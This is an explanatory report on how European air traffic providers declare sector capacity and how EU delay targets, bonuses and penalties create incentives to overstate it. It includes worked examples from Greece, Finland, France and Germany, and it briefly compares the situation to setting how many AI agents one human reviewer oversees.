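# Performance targets and economic pressure on declared air traffic capacity

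## What declared capacity is and who has a stake in it

Declared capacity is the number of aircraft per period, usually an hour, that an air traffic control organisation says a block of airspace can safely handle. When airlines plan more flights through the block than this number, some wait on the ground. Since 2012, the organisations that declare these numbers in Europe have worked under European Union targets for delay and cost, with bonuses and penalties. Airlines also press them for more capacity and lower charges.

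The formal name for such an organisation is an air navigation service provider, or provider for short. Most cover a single country. *Efficiency in European Air Traffic Management* (Standfuss, Hirte and colleagues, 2023) describes a provider's main task as avoiding mid-air collisions, which its controllers do by keeping aircraft apart vertically and horizontally. A provider has one or more control centres. Each centre splits its airspace into groups of sectors, and controllers hold licences for these sector groups.

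A sector is the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles at a time. In a busy sector, the team is usually an executive controller, who watches the radar and talks to the pilots, and a planning controller, who agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors how and at what height aircraft will enter and leave. The European delay targets concern en route sectors, which aircraft cross between airports.

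### Why workload sets the limit

More aircraft fit into a sector when the required distance between them is smaller, according to *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance for Assessment of Airport Capacity and Airspace Capacity* (2026), a draft handbook from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. In busy airspace, though, controllers reach their limit before the sector runs out of room. *Models to determine Airspace Capacity*, by staff at the FAA, the American aviation authority, argues that controllers' mental and physical work is a safer measure of capacity than geometry. IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, calls workload the primary element in setting capacity.

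The team has several small jobs to do for each aircraft. It accepts the aircraft from the neighbouring sector, answers the pilot's first call, checks its path against those of other aircraft, agrees a climb or descent, and hands it on. No single job takes long, but a backlog is dangerous because the aircraft keep moving while a controller catches up. The checking also grows faster than the traffic. Ten aircraft make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, though most pairs never come near each other.

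### How planners turn workload into a number

There is no universal rule for the calculation, as ICAO admits, and states use anything from simple observation to elaborate simulation. The simplest method in its handbook is an American rule of thumb. Planners assume that a sector works best with no more than 25 aircraft in any 15 minutes. Dividing 900 seconds by 25 gives 36 seconds of a controller's time per aircraft, and from there:

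aircraft in the sector at one time = 60 × average minutes in the sector ÷ 36

If aircraft take six minutes to cross, the answer is ten. For crossings of twelve minutes or more the table stops at 18.

Brazil's planners instead work from radio use, with the formula N = φT ÷ (ητ), where φ is the share of a controller's time free for planning separation, T the time an aircraft spends in the sector, η the number of radio exchanges per aircraft and τ the average length of an exchange. If φ is 60 per cent, T twelve minutes, η six and τ nine seconds, N is 8. The American table gives 18 for the same twelve-minute crossing. The Brazilian inputs are only a worked example, and experts in both countries adjust the raw figure for the traffic and the routes, but a gap that wide means the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

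EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe, has a more elaborate tool called CAPAN. Analysts run a day's traffic through a simulated sector. Each event, such as an entry or the start of a descent, triggers controller tasks, and each task has a weight in seconds. The software adds up the weights over a sliding hour, separately for the executive and the planning controller. Analysts normally repeat this 25 times with different entry times and aircraft performance, then find the traffic level at which recorded work reaches 70 per cent of the hour, or 42 minutes. That level is the sector's theoretical capacity, and anything above it counts as overload. The other 18 minutes are left for recovery and for work that no event triggers, such as general monitoring of the screen.

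The 70 per cent threshold is a convention fitted to one model's list of tasks, so it is less exact than it looks. Analysts arrived at it by tuning the first CAPAN studies alongside live simulations. A more detailed American model has a threshold of 90 per cent, but it uses a different task list, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. CAPAN also has a known weakness when the simulated traffic is light. Workload then rises almost in a straight line with the number of aircraft, and extending that line can give a capacity that is too high.

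### An estimate for ordinary days

Under ICAO's definition, declared capacity measures the ability to serve aircraft "during normal activities". Planners are supposed to take account of weather, staff, equipment and anything else that affects the controller's workload. In its 2025 position paper *For a safe, sustainable, affordable and performant European sky*, the European Transport Workers' Federation, a union body that speaks for air traffic staff, describes declared capacities as empirical figures that come from the usual traffic in a sector and reflect the most work its controllers can safely do.

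Controllers' workload depends on the pattern of traffic as well as the number of aircraft. A stream of similar aircraft in level flight, all heading the same way, is easy to handle, but the same number on crossing routes at different speeds, some climbing and some descending, is much harder. In CAPAN's output, similar entry counts often produce quite different workloads at different times of day. Thunderstorms add complexity with little warning, because pilots leave their planned routes and controllers have to discuss each detour with them.

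A shortage of controllers limits how many teams can work at once, though it doesn't change how much traffic each team can handle. With fewer teams, the provider merges sectors, so one team is responsible for a larger block of airspace with more traffic. The European Transport Workers' Federation points out that doubling the number of controllers less than doubles capacity, because dividing the airspace into smaller sectors makes the work more complex.

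A controller can therefore be overloaded, meaning that there is more traffic than he or she can handle safely, while the count is still below the declared number. On an easy day, the same controller might comfortably handle more than that number.

### From a declared number to a late departure

International rules tie flow control to this estimate. *Air Traffic Management ATFM Toolkit* (2026), from the providers' trade body CANSO, quotes the requirement that states use air traffic flow management (ATFM) wherever demand exceeds declared capacity or looks likely to. In European law, the same article of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 255/2010* (2010) that requires flow measures to prevent excessive demand compared with declared capacity also requires them to use the network's capacity "to the maximum extent possible".

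The provider first sends its sector capacities, and its plan for which sectors will be open, to the Network Manager, a central unit run by EUROCONTROL. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), EUROCONTROL's handbook for flow staff, distinguishes several versions of the capacity figure. Planned capacity appears in the network's published plan. Declared capacity, in the manual's narrower sense, is the more detailed figure that staff use in the weeks and days beforehand. Expected capacity is the figure in place at the end of the afternoon before the day of operations. On the day itself, the provider's flow desk uses a monitoring value, the number of flights it will accept into a sector per rolling hour. The desk can change that value for the day without changing the stored one.

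Meanwhile the Network Manager forecasts demand, usually by taking the traffic from the same weekday one or two weeks earlier and adding the flights that airlines intend to operate. Its staff and the flow desk compare each sector's load with its monitoring value. Where the load is too high, the desk first looks for an alternative to restricting traffic, such as opening an extra sector or rerouting some flights. If it finds none, it requests a regulation, which limits the rate at which flights may enter the sector for a set time.

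The provider makes the decision. Network Manager staff can argue against a regulation, but if they and the provider can't agree the day before, the staff apply it anyway and may log the case for later review. The provider also makes the final decision on the official reason for the regulation. "ATC capacity" applies when traffic exceeds the plan, and "ATC staffing" applies when the centre cannot deliver the plan, usually because controllers are missing.

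Suppose a sector's declared capacity is 40 flights an hour and 46 flights plan to enter between ten and eleven. The Network Manager's computer gives each flight a take-off time, normally in the order in which they planned to enter the sector, so that six arrive after eleven. A flight due to take off at 9.20 may now get 9.45, and those 25 minutes are en route ATFM delay. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/317* (2019) defines this delay as the calculated take-off time, which the Network Manager allocates, minus the estimated take-off time. The estimate follows the airline's latest departure time, so the delay mostly excludes the airline's own lateness. The indicator averages the minutes of delay over all flights in the year and covers every cause of flow delay except exceptional events, such as strikes that cut capacity abnormally.

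Traffic can slightly exceed the limit because a regulation does not delay flights that are already in the air when it begins, or flights from outside the area that the Network Manager covers. The monitoring value is, in Pierre's wording, the point beyond which staff may consider acting together, so exceeding it does not by itself stop any flights. The flow desk is responsible if an overload occurs because it left its values out of date.

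The European Transport Workers' Federation objects that delay measures the lack of capacity instead of capacity itself, and that a delayed flight is often a sign of the safety system working. The federation has an interest in this argument, since its members would rather not answer for delay, but the arithmetic supports it. If the provider in the example declares 46 instead of 40, the delay disappears from the statistics whether or not the team can handle 46 aircraft, so delay figures alone can't show whether a sector has enough capacity or its declared number is too high.

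### What each party stands to gain or lose

A provider is a local monopoly. An airline that dislikes the service over Belgium can burn more fuel to fly around it, but it can't hire a different controller. This makes it hard to judge from prices whether a provider is efficient, as Standfuss and colleagues note, so regulators compare providers and set targets instead. Airlines pay the provider to cross its airspace, so more traffic generally means more income, and delay can bring a penalty. But the provider is also responsible for what happens if it declares too much capacity, and it has to pay for the controllers who would make a higher capacity safe.

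Controllers work with declared capacity minute by minute. Their union body says that cost pressure and recent collapses in revenue have led several providers to cut staff or put off training. Controllers also benefit from a lower declared capacity, which gives them easier shifts and a better case for recruitment. They are best placed to know about overload, but they also benefit when others believe their reports of it.

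Delay and charges both cost airlines money, and a higher declared capacity seems likely to reduce delay without an obvious increase in charges. Airlines and their passengers also bear the collision risk, but airlines see every late departure and do not see how hard a controller is working on a given afternoon.

The authorities that oversee the providers handle no traffic. Under the European Commission's 2019 regulation, a national supervisory authority draws up a performance plan with local targets, monitors the results, and must tell the Commission at once if the targets are missed or at risk. It has to answer to the Commission for delay and cost as well as deal with its own country's provider. The Commission sets the Union-wide targets and checks whether the national plans are consistent with them. Its stake is political because the targets are part of the Single European Sky, the EU's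 long effort to make national airspaces work as one network, and missed targets reflect badly on that effort.

The Performance Review Board of the Single European Sky, formerly the Performance Review Body, advises the Commission. Its *SES Performance and Charging Scheme* explains that the Board recommends target levels, analyses each year's results and publishes recommendations. For 2029 the Commission settled on a target of half a minute of delay per flight. The Network Manager calculates the delay and warns the Commission when performance slips, but it also helps providers reach their targets.

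So the organisation that declares capacity earns its revenue from traffic, and regulators judge it partly on how little that traffic is delayed. Delay per flight comes close to measuring throughput, though it is not strictly the same, because it counts the flights that could not go through on time. These incentives might push declared capacity, which is meant to protect a supervisor's attention, above what is safe. The provider could also hire more controllers, or keep its declared capacity unchanged and accept the penalty. Europe has more than a decade of experience that can show how providers respond.

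The answer also matters outside aviation. Companies now give long tasks to AI agents, programs that work through many steps with little human help, and ask people to review what the agents do. Somebody has to set an agents-per-reviewer limit, the largest number of agents whose work one person should check at a time. If the company selling or using the agents' output sets that limit, it gets more output for the same wage with each extra agent per reviewer.

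## How the delay target is set and what it measures

The European delay target is a ceiling on a yearly average:

average delay per flight = minutes of en route ATFM delay ÷ number of flights

The average delay per flight includes flights that leave on time, so it is much lower than the typical wait of a delayed flight. Fink (2026) reported in *Eurocontrol meldet Rekordsommer mit weniger Verspätungen*, on the German aviation site airliners.de, that flow restrictions affected 21 per cent of flights in EUROCONTROL's network from June to August 2026. The delay, including delay from airport restrictions, averaged 3.3 minutes across all flights, or about 16 minutes per delayed flight.

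A country's average is the delay its airspace causes divided by the number of flights that cross it. National averages tend to be lower than the Union-wide average because a flight that crosses three countries counts in all three national totals but only once in the Union's, while its delay goes to only one country. If 100 flights all cross the same three countries and each country causes 30 minutes of delay, the average is 0.9 minutes per flight for the whole area but 0.3 for each country. The same arithmetic applies to control centres. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026) reports a 2025 average of 1.7 minutes per flight for the network, but above 1.3 for only one centre, Marseille.

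A yearly average also mixes quiet months with busy ones. From June to September 2025 the network averaged 3.0 minutes. Given that summer's traffic of about 35,000 flights a day (EUROCONTROL, *Special #FlashBriefing*, 2025), the other eight months must have averaged roughly 0.9. Providers meet or miss a yearly target mainly on summer days, when their sectors are fullest and a declared capacity that is too high would do the most harm.

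### From a Union-wide target to a national one

The Commission sets targets for multi-year spans called reference periods. The current one, RP4, runs from 2025 to 2029. According to the Performance Review Board of the Single European Sky, the Board advised on a range for each target in September 2023, the Commission published its ranges in November, and interested parties could comment until December. The Board gave its final advice in March 2024. In June the Commission adopted a ceiling of 0.9 minutes of delay per flight for 2025, falling to 0.7 in 2026, 0.6 in 2027 and 0.5 in 2028 and 2029. The same decision contains targets for safety management, the directness of routes and cost.

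No single provider can meet or miss a Union-wide average, so the Network Manager's Network Operations Plan contains a reference value for each country. The values vary widely. For 2025, Greece's was 0.34 minutes and Estonia's was 0.06. Estonia has lost much of its overflight traffic because of Russia's war against Ukraine, and told the European Commission that it needed no extra measures to reach its targets, according to *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/1034* (2026).

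Each country then writes a performance plan, alone or with its neighbours, that sets its own yearly delay targets. The Commission checks that the plan is complete and compares each target with the reference value, taking account of local circumstances. If it finds a target inconsistent with the Union-wide one, the country has three months to submit a revised plan. The Commission can also ask for corrective measures.

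The Network Manager also has binding targets. *EU adopts Network Performance Plan 2025–2029*, from ERA, the association of Europe's regional airlines, lists a cut of up to 30 per cent in en route and airport flow delay among the plan's aims. The Network Manager therefore both calculates the delay and has a target for reducing it.

### How Greece's plan failed and then passed

Greece submitted its RP4 plan in autumn 2024. It proposed a delay target of 0.69 minutes per flight for 2025, about twice its reference value, and again proposed double the reference value for 2026. Its targets matched the reference values from 2027.

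| Greece, minutes per flight | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Manager's reference value | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Greece's proposal, 2024 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Greece's revised target, 2025 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In the dispute set out in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1040* (2025), Greece argued that its provider had fallen behind on recruitment and investment in the previous period and still depended on old equipment, which it would replace only later in RP4. A new forecast in October 2024 also showed traffic growing faster. Greece planned to increase the number of working controllers at its control centre by 35 per cent over the five years.

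The Commission rejected this in May 2025. It pointed out that Greece had left out some of the measures the Network Operations Plan recommended, and it thought Greece could do more to make up for its late start. It ordered Greece to bring the 2025 and 2026 targets into line and, in the same decision, to lower its cost targets.

Greece sent a revised plan in August and completed it in October. Its delay targets now matched the reference values in every year. The Performance Review Board doubted that the planned measures were enough to reach them, and the European Commission agreed that Greece should add more. The Commission still accepted the targets, according to the Polish text of its decision, *Decyzja Komisji (UE) 2026/1032* (2026). It also welcomed the targets Greece had added for completing certain investments on time, which carried financial consequences.

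The acceptance is dated 23 April 2026, almost four months after the end of the first year it covered. By then EUROCONTROL had already published the 2025 result for the Athens control centre, which was 0.8 minutes of delay per flight, 69 per cent of it due to staffing. Athens handles only part of Greek airspace, so this is not the national result, but it suggests that Greece's first proposal was closer than its final target to what its provider could deliver.

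Greece was the only country in the May 2025 decision whose en route delay targets the European Commission rejected. The Commission accepted the targets in the joint plan of Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, despite "strong doubts" that the plan's measures would achieve them. It singled out DFS, the German provider, whose measures it considered insufficient for the traffic expected in RP4. The formal test compares a target with a reference value, so a country can pass by setting a suitable target even if its provider may not have enough controllers to meet it. The Commission addresses staffing in comments and recommendations.

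### Targets and results

Every reference period so far has had the same target for its final year.

| Reference period | Union-wide target, en route minutes per flight |
|---|---|
| RP1, 2012–2014 | 0.5 by 2014 |
| RP2, 2015–2019 | 0.5 in each year |
| RP3, 2020–2024, as set in 2019 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 |
| RP3, as revised in 2021 | 0.35 for 2021, then 0.5 in each year to 2024 |
| RP4, 2025–2029 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 |

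The Commission revised the RP3 targets because the pandemic had sharply reduced air traffic. With so few flights, a ceiling of 0.9 minutes for 2021 would have taken no effort to meet, so the Commission lowered it to 0.35. Traffic then recovered, and delay rose well above the ceiling. For RP4, the Commission again started at 0.9 minutes and planned to reach 0.5 by the end of the period.

Most of the latest results cover a larger area than the targets do. The EU scheme covers 29 countries, whose providers handled over 9.5 million flights in 2024, according to CANSO's *New EU report highlights need for greater investment in Europe’s air traffic*. The results below are for EUROCONTROL's wider network, which also includes countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye and had 11.1 million flights in 2025. The summer figures cover only the busiest months, which have no separate Union-wide target.

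| Span | En route minutes per flight, EUROCONTROL's area | EU target for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, whole year | 2.13 | 0.5 |
| 2025, whole year | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| June–August 2025 | 3.1 | no summer target |
| June–August 2026 | 2.6 | no summer target |

Average delay in 2024 was the highest in decades, according to EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report (PRR) 2024*. It was lower in 2025 than in any of the previous three years, so it also exceeded 1.7 minutes in 2022 and 2023, when the EU target was half a minute.

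The EU as a whole must have missed its 2025 target of 0.9 minutes of en route delay per flight. France, Germany and Spain together caused 63 per cent of the whole network's en route delay that year, or about 1.07 minutes for every flight in the network. The EU area has fewer flights, so its average must have been higher than that. The EU indicator excludes exceptional events such as some strikes, but strikes and similar disruptions caused only about 0.1 minutes of delay per flight across the network. Subtracting all of that from the three countries' delay would still leave about 0.97 minutes per flight, which is above the target.

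A drop in weather delay accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement from 2024 to 2025. This estimate applies EUROCONTROL's figures for the fall in delay, 38 per cent for weather and 12 per cent for capacity and staffing, to each cause's share of the total. Weather caused more than half of the en route delay on 43 days in 2024 and on 23 days in 2025. EUROCONTROL also gives some credit to better planning across the network. But capacity and staffing still caused about one minute of delay per flight in 2025, which is more than the EU's target for all causes together.

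Fink reports that capacity and staffing caused 49 per cent of the 2.6 minutes of en route delay in the summer of 2026, thunderstorms 43 per cent and industrial action 1 per cent. Average delay for the year to early July was 19.4 per cent lower than in 2025, according to EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing Week 27* (2026). If that improvement lasts until December, the average for the year will be about 1.4 minutes in the wider area, compared with an EU target of 0.7 minutes for 2026.

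Some providers meet their national targets. Portugal's plan for 2025 allowed 0.30 minutes of delay per flight, and by late September, with most of the summer over, NAV Portugal (2025) reported an average of 0.26.

### Whether delay is a fair measure of capacity

The European Transport Workers' Federation objects that delay records only missing capacity. It also argues that delay does not rise in proportion to the shortage, and a simple queue shows that it is right about this. If a sector has a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour and demand is 46 flights an hour for three hours, the backlog grows by six flights an hour to 18. If demand then drops to 34 flights an hour, the backlog takes three more hours to clear, and total delay comes to 3,240 minutes.

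Now suppose the provider declares 42. The backlog peaks at 12 and clears in an hour and a half, and total delay is 1,620 minutes. Raising the declared number by 5 per cent has halved the delay. Real traffic is messier, since some flights reroute and others cancel, but delay near the limit is still very sensitive to the declared number. A provider's delay statistics therefore improve greatly whether it finds room for two more flights an hour through better routes or just declares a higher number.

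The European Transport Workers' Federation also complains that providers have only limited influence over many causes of delay, such as the weather, the mix of traffic and their neighbours' capacity, and there is good evidence for this. Dutch airspace had slightly fewer flights in 2025, and EUROCONTROL thinks higher Dutch charges may have pushed some traffic into France and Belgium. In one week of June 2026, Greece caused 14 per cent of the network's en route delay, which EUROCONTROL's *Flash Briefing 2026* (2026) attributes to capacity, staffing and demand connected with the crisis in the Middle East. A provider can do little about extra traffic caused by a war, but it can have more controllers ready to handle it.

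Some providers also publish a figure that counts only the delay from causes they can control. *En-route punctuality*, in the annual report of the Belgian provider skeyes, gives this delay as 3.0 seconds per flight for 2025. This is a fairer test of management than a total that includes delay from thunderstorms. It is also easier for the provider to make this figure look better, because the provider makes the final decision on the official reason for each restriction.

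The federation would prefer targets for throughput, or for the capacity that actually exists, with delay used only to show where to look for shortages. A provider would then no longer look good because its traffic had disappeared, as Estonia's has. But throughput also depends on demand, so a throughput target would make the same provider look bad because of the lost traffic. A target for existing capacity has a worse problem, because the provider declares that capacity itself and could improve its score by declaring more, even on days when no extra aircraft came. If the concern is inflated declarations, a capacity target is riskier than the delay target it would replace.

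Delay has two strong advantages as a measure. It is easy to calculate, because the Network Manager uses the same method and existing take-off times for every country, and nobody has to agree on how much work a controller can do. It also harms airlines and passengers. *US ATC-Caused Delays Outpaced Traffic Growth* (2026), from IATA, the international airline association, lists extra fuel, crew time, maintenance and disrupted schedules among the costs. It estimates that delays attributable to the FAA cost US airlines and their passengers about 10.9 billion dollars between 2015 and 2025. IATA represents airlines, so it has a strong incentive to estimate high, but few people would say that the true cost is small.

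The American record also weakens the federation's claim that the European rules are the main cause of Europe's shortage of capacity. Air traffic control delay in the United States, excluding weather, rose by 143 per cent over that decade, while flights rose by only 4.9 per cent. The United States is outside the European scheme, so a serious shortage can arise without it. The European rules may still have made Europe's shortage worse.

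However, en route delay is only part of the delay that passengers experience. Flights in Europe left an average of 14.6 minutes late in 2025 from all causes, and en route restrictions directly accounted for 1.7 of those minutes. Some of the rest was the knock-on effect of earlier restrictions, since a late aircraft is late for its next flight too. The indicator also leaves out the extra distance that airlines fly to avoid a congested sector.

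Delay is a reasonably good measure of how a capacity shortage affects the people on board, but a poor measure of capacity itself. When delay falls, a regulator needs to know whether declared capacity also changed and, if so, what study of controllers' workload supported the change.

### What years of missed targets can do

The European Transport Workers' Federation says that unrealistic targets lead providers to treat delay as just "another cost element". A provider that expects to miss its target whatever it does will budget for the penalty and carry on. The federation offers no data for this, and it represents staff who would like softer targets. Still, the idea is plausible and partly fits what happened in Greece. The Greek authorities first asked for a target that their provider had some chance of meeting. When the Commission refused, they adopted one that the Commission's advisers doubted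 the provider could reach.

When targets are missed repeatedly, providers can also learn to expect looser ones. The ceiling for 2024 was 0.5 minutes, the wider network averaged 2.13, and the ceiling for 2025 was raised to 0.9. The Commission had good reasons to set a realistic target, since one that nobody can reach is useless for planning. But after seeing the ceiling raised, a provider may reasonably wait for it to rise again instead of paying for controllers who take years to train.

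Providers could also respond by raising declared capacity. They set this figure themselves, and the queue example shows that a small increase can remove a lot of delay. But delay stayed far above the target for at least four years, which would not have happened if providers as a group had been willing to declare whatever capacity the target required. The averages can't rule out smaller increases, or increases at particular centres, because a provider may raise its declared capacity too far and still miss the target.

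The temptation to overstate capacity is probably greatest for providers close to their delay target. If a provider has 0.8 minutes of delay against a target of 0.34, declaring slightly more capacity makes little difference to whether it passes. Two more flights an hour in a few busy sectors could decide the result for a provider at 0.32 against a target of 0.30. A search for inflated numbers would therefore best start with providers that only just meet their targets, rather than those with the worst delay. This would not hold if providers far above their targets still paid more for every extra minute, because they too would gain from each small reduction.

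## How bonuses and penalties for delay are calculated

Under the European Commission's 2019 regulation, the penalty grows with delay only inside a narrow range just above the provider's delay target, and beyond that range it stays the same. A provider inside the range can lose a lot of money over one or two afternoons of heavy delay, while one with three times the permitted delay saves nothing by cutting it slightly.

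### The formula

Every national performance plan must include a financial incentive for en route delay. The national supervisory authority chooses most of the numbers, after consulting the airlines and the provider. The calculation for a given year has five steps:

1. Subtract the pivot value from the provider's average delay per flight. The pivot value normally equals the provider's part of the national delay target.
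2. Check whether the difference falls inside the dead band, a range that extends equally far above and below the pivot value. If it does, no bonus or penalty is due.
3. If delay is above the dead band, work out the penalty as a percentage of the provider's determined costs, the costs set in advance that it may recover from airlines. The percentage rises on a "smooth sliding scale" until delay exceeds the pivot value by an amount called the alert threshold. From there on, the provider pays the maximum.
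4. If delay is below the dead band, work out the bonus in the same way.
5. Two years later, lower the unit rate that airlines pay, to return the penalty to them, or raise it to collect the bonus.

If the sliding scale is a straight line, the penalty between the edge of the dead band and the alert threshold is:

penalty = M × C × (d − p − b) ÷ (a − b)

Here M is the maximum percentage, C the determined costs, d the average delay, p the pivot value, b the distance from the pivot value to the edge of the dead band, and a the alert threshold.

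The Commission sets the alert threshold together with the Union-wide targets. A country may ask to revise its own targets if its reference value moves by at least this threshold. The threshold also determines where the penalty stops growing, although it has no obvious connection with what delay costs airlines.

The maximum bonus may not exceed 2 per cent of determined costs, and the maximum penalty must be at least as large as the maximum bonus. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum percentage for the penalty. A country that offers no bonus could therefore choose a very small penalty, although the incentive is supposed to have a "material impact on revenue at risk". Countries may add separate incentives for environmental or local targets, worth up to 2 per cent in bonuses and 4 per cent in penalties.

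Airlines pay for any bonus through higher charges. Any penalty lowers their charges, but only two years later, so an airline that has left the route by then gets nothing back for the delays it suffered. Because the pivot value normally follows the target, a country that negotiates a looser target also reduces its provider's likely penalty. Greece's dispute with the Commission over a target of 0.69 or 0.34 minutes was therefore probably partly about money.

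### Finland's three seconds

Finland's pivot value for 2025 is 0.05 minutes, or three seconds, of delay per flight. *Parameters for the calculation of financial advantages or disadvantages*, by Traficom, the agency that supervises Finland's provider, gives a dead band from 0.045 to 0.055 minutes, within which no bonus or penalty applies. From 0.055 to 0.065 minutes, the penalty rises with the delay. The maximum penalty is 2 per cent of determined costs and the maximum bonus is zero, according to Traficom's *Final RP4 Performance Plan Finland*.

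For 2025 the plan allows the provider, Fintraffic ANS, 23.7 million euros of en route staff costs and 14.0 million of other operating costs. The table applies the percentages to the total of 37.7 million. Determined costs also include depreciation and the cost of capital, so the real penalties would be somewhat higher.

| Average delay, minutes per flight | In seconds | Percentage of determined costs | Approximate penalty |
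|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 0 | 0 | none, and no bonus |
| 0.055 | 3.3 | 0 | none |
| 0.060 | 3.6 | 1 | €377,000 |
| 0.065 | 3.9 | 2 | €755,000 |
| 0.500 | 30 | 2 | €755,000 |

The penalty rises from zero to its maximum as delay increases by 0.6 seconds per flight. If 200,000 flights a year cross Finnish airspace, that is 2,000 minutes of delay, less than the 3,240 minutes the overloaded sector in the earlier queue example produced in one afternoon. Fintraffic would pay about 380 euros for each minute within the penalty range and nothing for minutes outside it.

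Even the maximum penalty makes little difference to airlines. Charges depend on service units, which are calculated by multiplying the distance flown, in hundreds of kilometres, by the square root of the aircraft's maximum take-off weight divided by 50 tonnes. A 78-tonne airliner that flies 500 kilometres through Finnish airspace uses about 6.25 units. Traficom's *RP4 Annex A Enroute reporting tables* put the planned cost per unit in 2025 at about 60 euros, in 2022 prices, so the airline pays roughly 375 euros for the flight. A 2 per cent penalty would reduce that by about 7.50 euros.

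Finland originally proposed a dead band of only 0.002 minutes on each side of the pivot value. According to Traficom's *RP4 Annex Y Verification of completeness*, the check of its draft plan found this too narrow to allow for minor variations, and Finland widened it to 0.005 minutes. Traficom argued that any wider band would eliminate the sliding scale. The alert threshold of 0.015 minutes seems to have left room for a slightly wider band, but the scale would have become even steeper.

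The published pivot values fall to 0.02 minutes by 2028, when the maximum penalty would apply from 0.035 minutes, or 2.1 seconds. Fintraffic will probably still pay no penalty, because its en route delay has been at or near zero since 2008, except in 2011 and 2014. Traficom reports that this performance costs little or nothing more than meeting the target. A bonus would make airlines pay extra for a service they would get anyway.

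### France and Germany

France's provider, DSNA, averaged 3.6 minutes of en route delay per flight from June to August 2025, according to EUROCONTROL. About 29 per cent of the European network's flights that year took place in those three months. If French traffic followed the same pattern, DSNA's average for the year was at least one minute, even with no delay in the other nine months.

The following example uses round numbers for a provider roughly the size of DSNA or its German counterpart, DFS. The provider has determined costs of one billion euros, a pivot value of 0.40 minutes, a dead band of 0.02 minutes on each side, an alert threshold of 0.10 and a maximum penalty of 2 per cent. At 0.46 minutes of delay it owes ten million euros. At 0.50 minutes it owes the maximum of 20 million, and it owes the same at 1.50 minutes. With a maximum of 0.5 per cent, which the regulation does not rule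 out, it would owe at most five million.

Airlines, in contrast, pay for every minute of delay. EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* estimates that delay that year cost airspace users about 2.8 billion euros. The average delay was 2.13 minutes per flight, so each minute cost roughly 120 euros. If the provider in the example handles three million flights a year, a rise in average delay from half a minute to a minute and a half costs airlines about 360 million euros, while it costs the provider nothing.

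A provider can also greatly reduce delays and still owe the same penalty. DFS's *Air traffic in Germany 2025* (2026) puts the average delay caused by air traffic control at around 30 seconds per flight, down from 50 seconds in 2024. With the parameters in the example, DFS would owe 20 million euros in both years despite the 20-second reduction. Raising the pivot value by three seconds, from 0.40 to 0.45 minutes, would lower the 2025 penalty to 7.5 million euros.

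France and Germany also belong to a joint airspace block, FABEC, with Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland. When countries write their performance plan as a block, the European Commission's regulation makes each member's bonus or penalty depend on the block's delay as well as its own. If the block's delay is above the dead band around its pivot value, no member can earn a bonus, and those above their individual ranges pay penalties. If it is below the dead band, no member pays a penalty, and those below their individual ranges earn bonuses.

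FABEC averaged 1.80 minutes of delay per flight from January to October 2024, against a guideline of 0.40, according to FABEC's *Capacity October 2024* (2024). At that level, even a member with no delay of its own gets no bonus. The rule gives members a reason to help each other, for example by taking a neighbour's traffic through a quieter sector. But a small provider can do little about delay in France, so its chance of a bonus depends mostly on other providers.

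### Which minutes count

A national authority may adjust the pivot value in two ways, a process the regulation calls modulation. It can update the value to reflect unexpected changes in traffic, and it can limit the incentive to certain causes of delay. It has to describe its method in the performance plan and use that method for the whole reference period.

To adjust for traffic, the authority uses the reference value that the Network Manager publishes each November for the following year. Finland has chosen this option, so its en route pivot value becomes the updated reference value. The adjustment protects a provider when, for example, a war sends other countries' traffic through its airspace. It covers only changes that the Network Manager can foresee by November, so it does not help with an unexpected surge the following June.

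If the authority limits the causes of delay that count towards bonuses and penalties, only six remain: capacity (C), routing (R), staffing (S), equipment (T), airspace management (M) and special events (P). Delays from weather and strikes are then left out, but they still count towards the delay target unless they result from exceptional events, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/3128* (2024) excludes. A storm or strike is exceptional only if the Network Manager has also activated Europe's aviation crisis cell, so the provider cannot make that decision itself. A country can therefore miss its target because of ordinary thunderstorms while its provider owes no penalty, or even earns a bonus.

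Limiting which causes of delay count toward bonuses and penalties is fairer to providers and also safer. Weather is probably the most important cause to exclude for safety, because a penalty for weather delay would give a provider a reason to accept too many aircraft when controllers need more room.

Whether to count strikes is more contentious. IATA's *Air Traffic Control Delays in Europe* includes industrial action among the causes within a provider's control, alongside the same six categories. A provider can settle a dispute over its own rosters, but it can do little about a national strike over pensions. Counting strikes matters most in a country where they are frequent. EUROCONTROL reports that flights across the network had more than 300,000 minutes of delay on 3 July 2025, when controllers in France were on strike. Spread over three million flights, that is a tenth of a minute each,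 equal to the entire alert threshold in the French and German example.

For France and Germany in 2024, however, the choice of causes probably would not have affected the penalty. FABEC reported that the six listed causes led to an average delay of 1.12 minutes per flight across its area, against a guideline of 0.28. That is four times the guideline, compared with four and a half times for all causes together.

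### Weather or staffing

The provider has the final say on the official reason for a restriction, so when only the six causes count, it can save money by classifying delay as weather. The choice is often a matter of judgement. On a stormy afternoon with two controllers off sick, for example, "weather" and "staffing" each describe part of the problem.

For example, a provider might have one million flights, 300 million euros of determined costs and a pivot value of 0.28 minutes of delay per flight for the six causes. Its dead band ends at 0.30 minutes, and it pays the maximum penalty of 2 per cent of determined costs from 0.36. With 0.33 minutes of delay per flight from those causes, it would owe half the maximum, or three million euros. Recording 30,000 of its 330,000 minutes as weather instead of staffing would eliminate the penalty, saving 100 euros per relabelled minute without reducing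 the actual delay.

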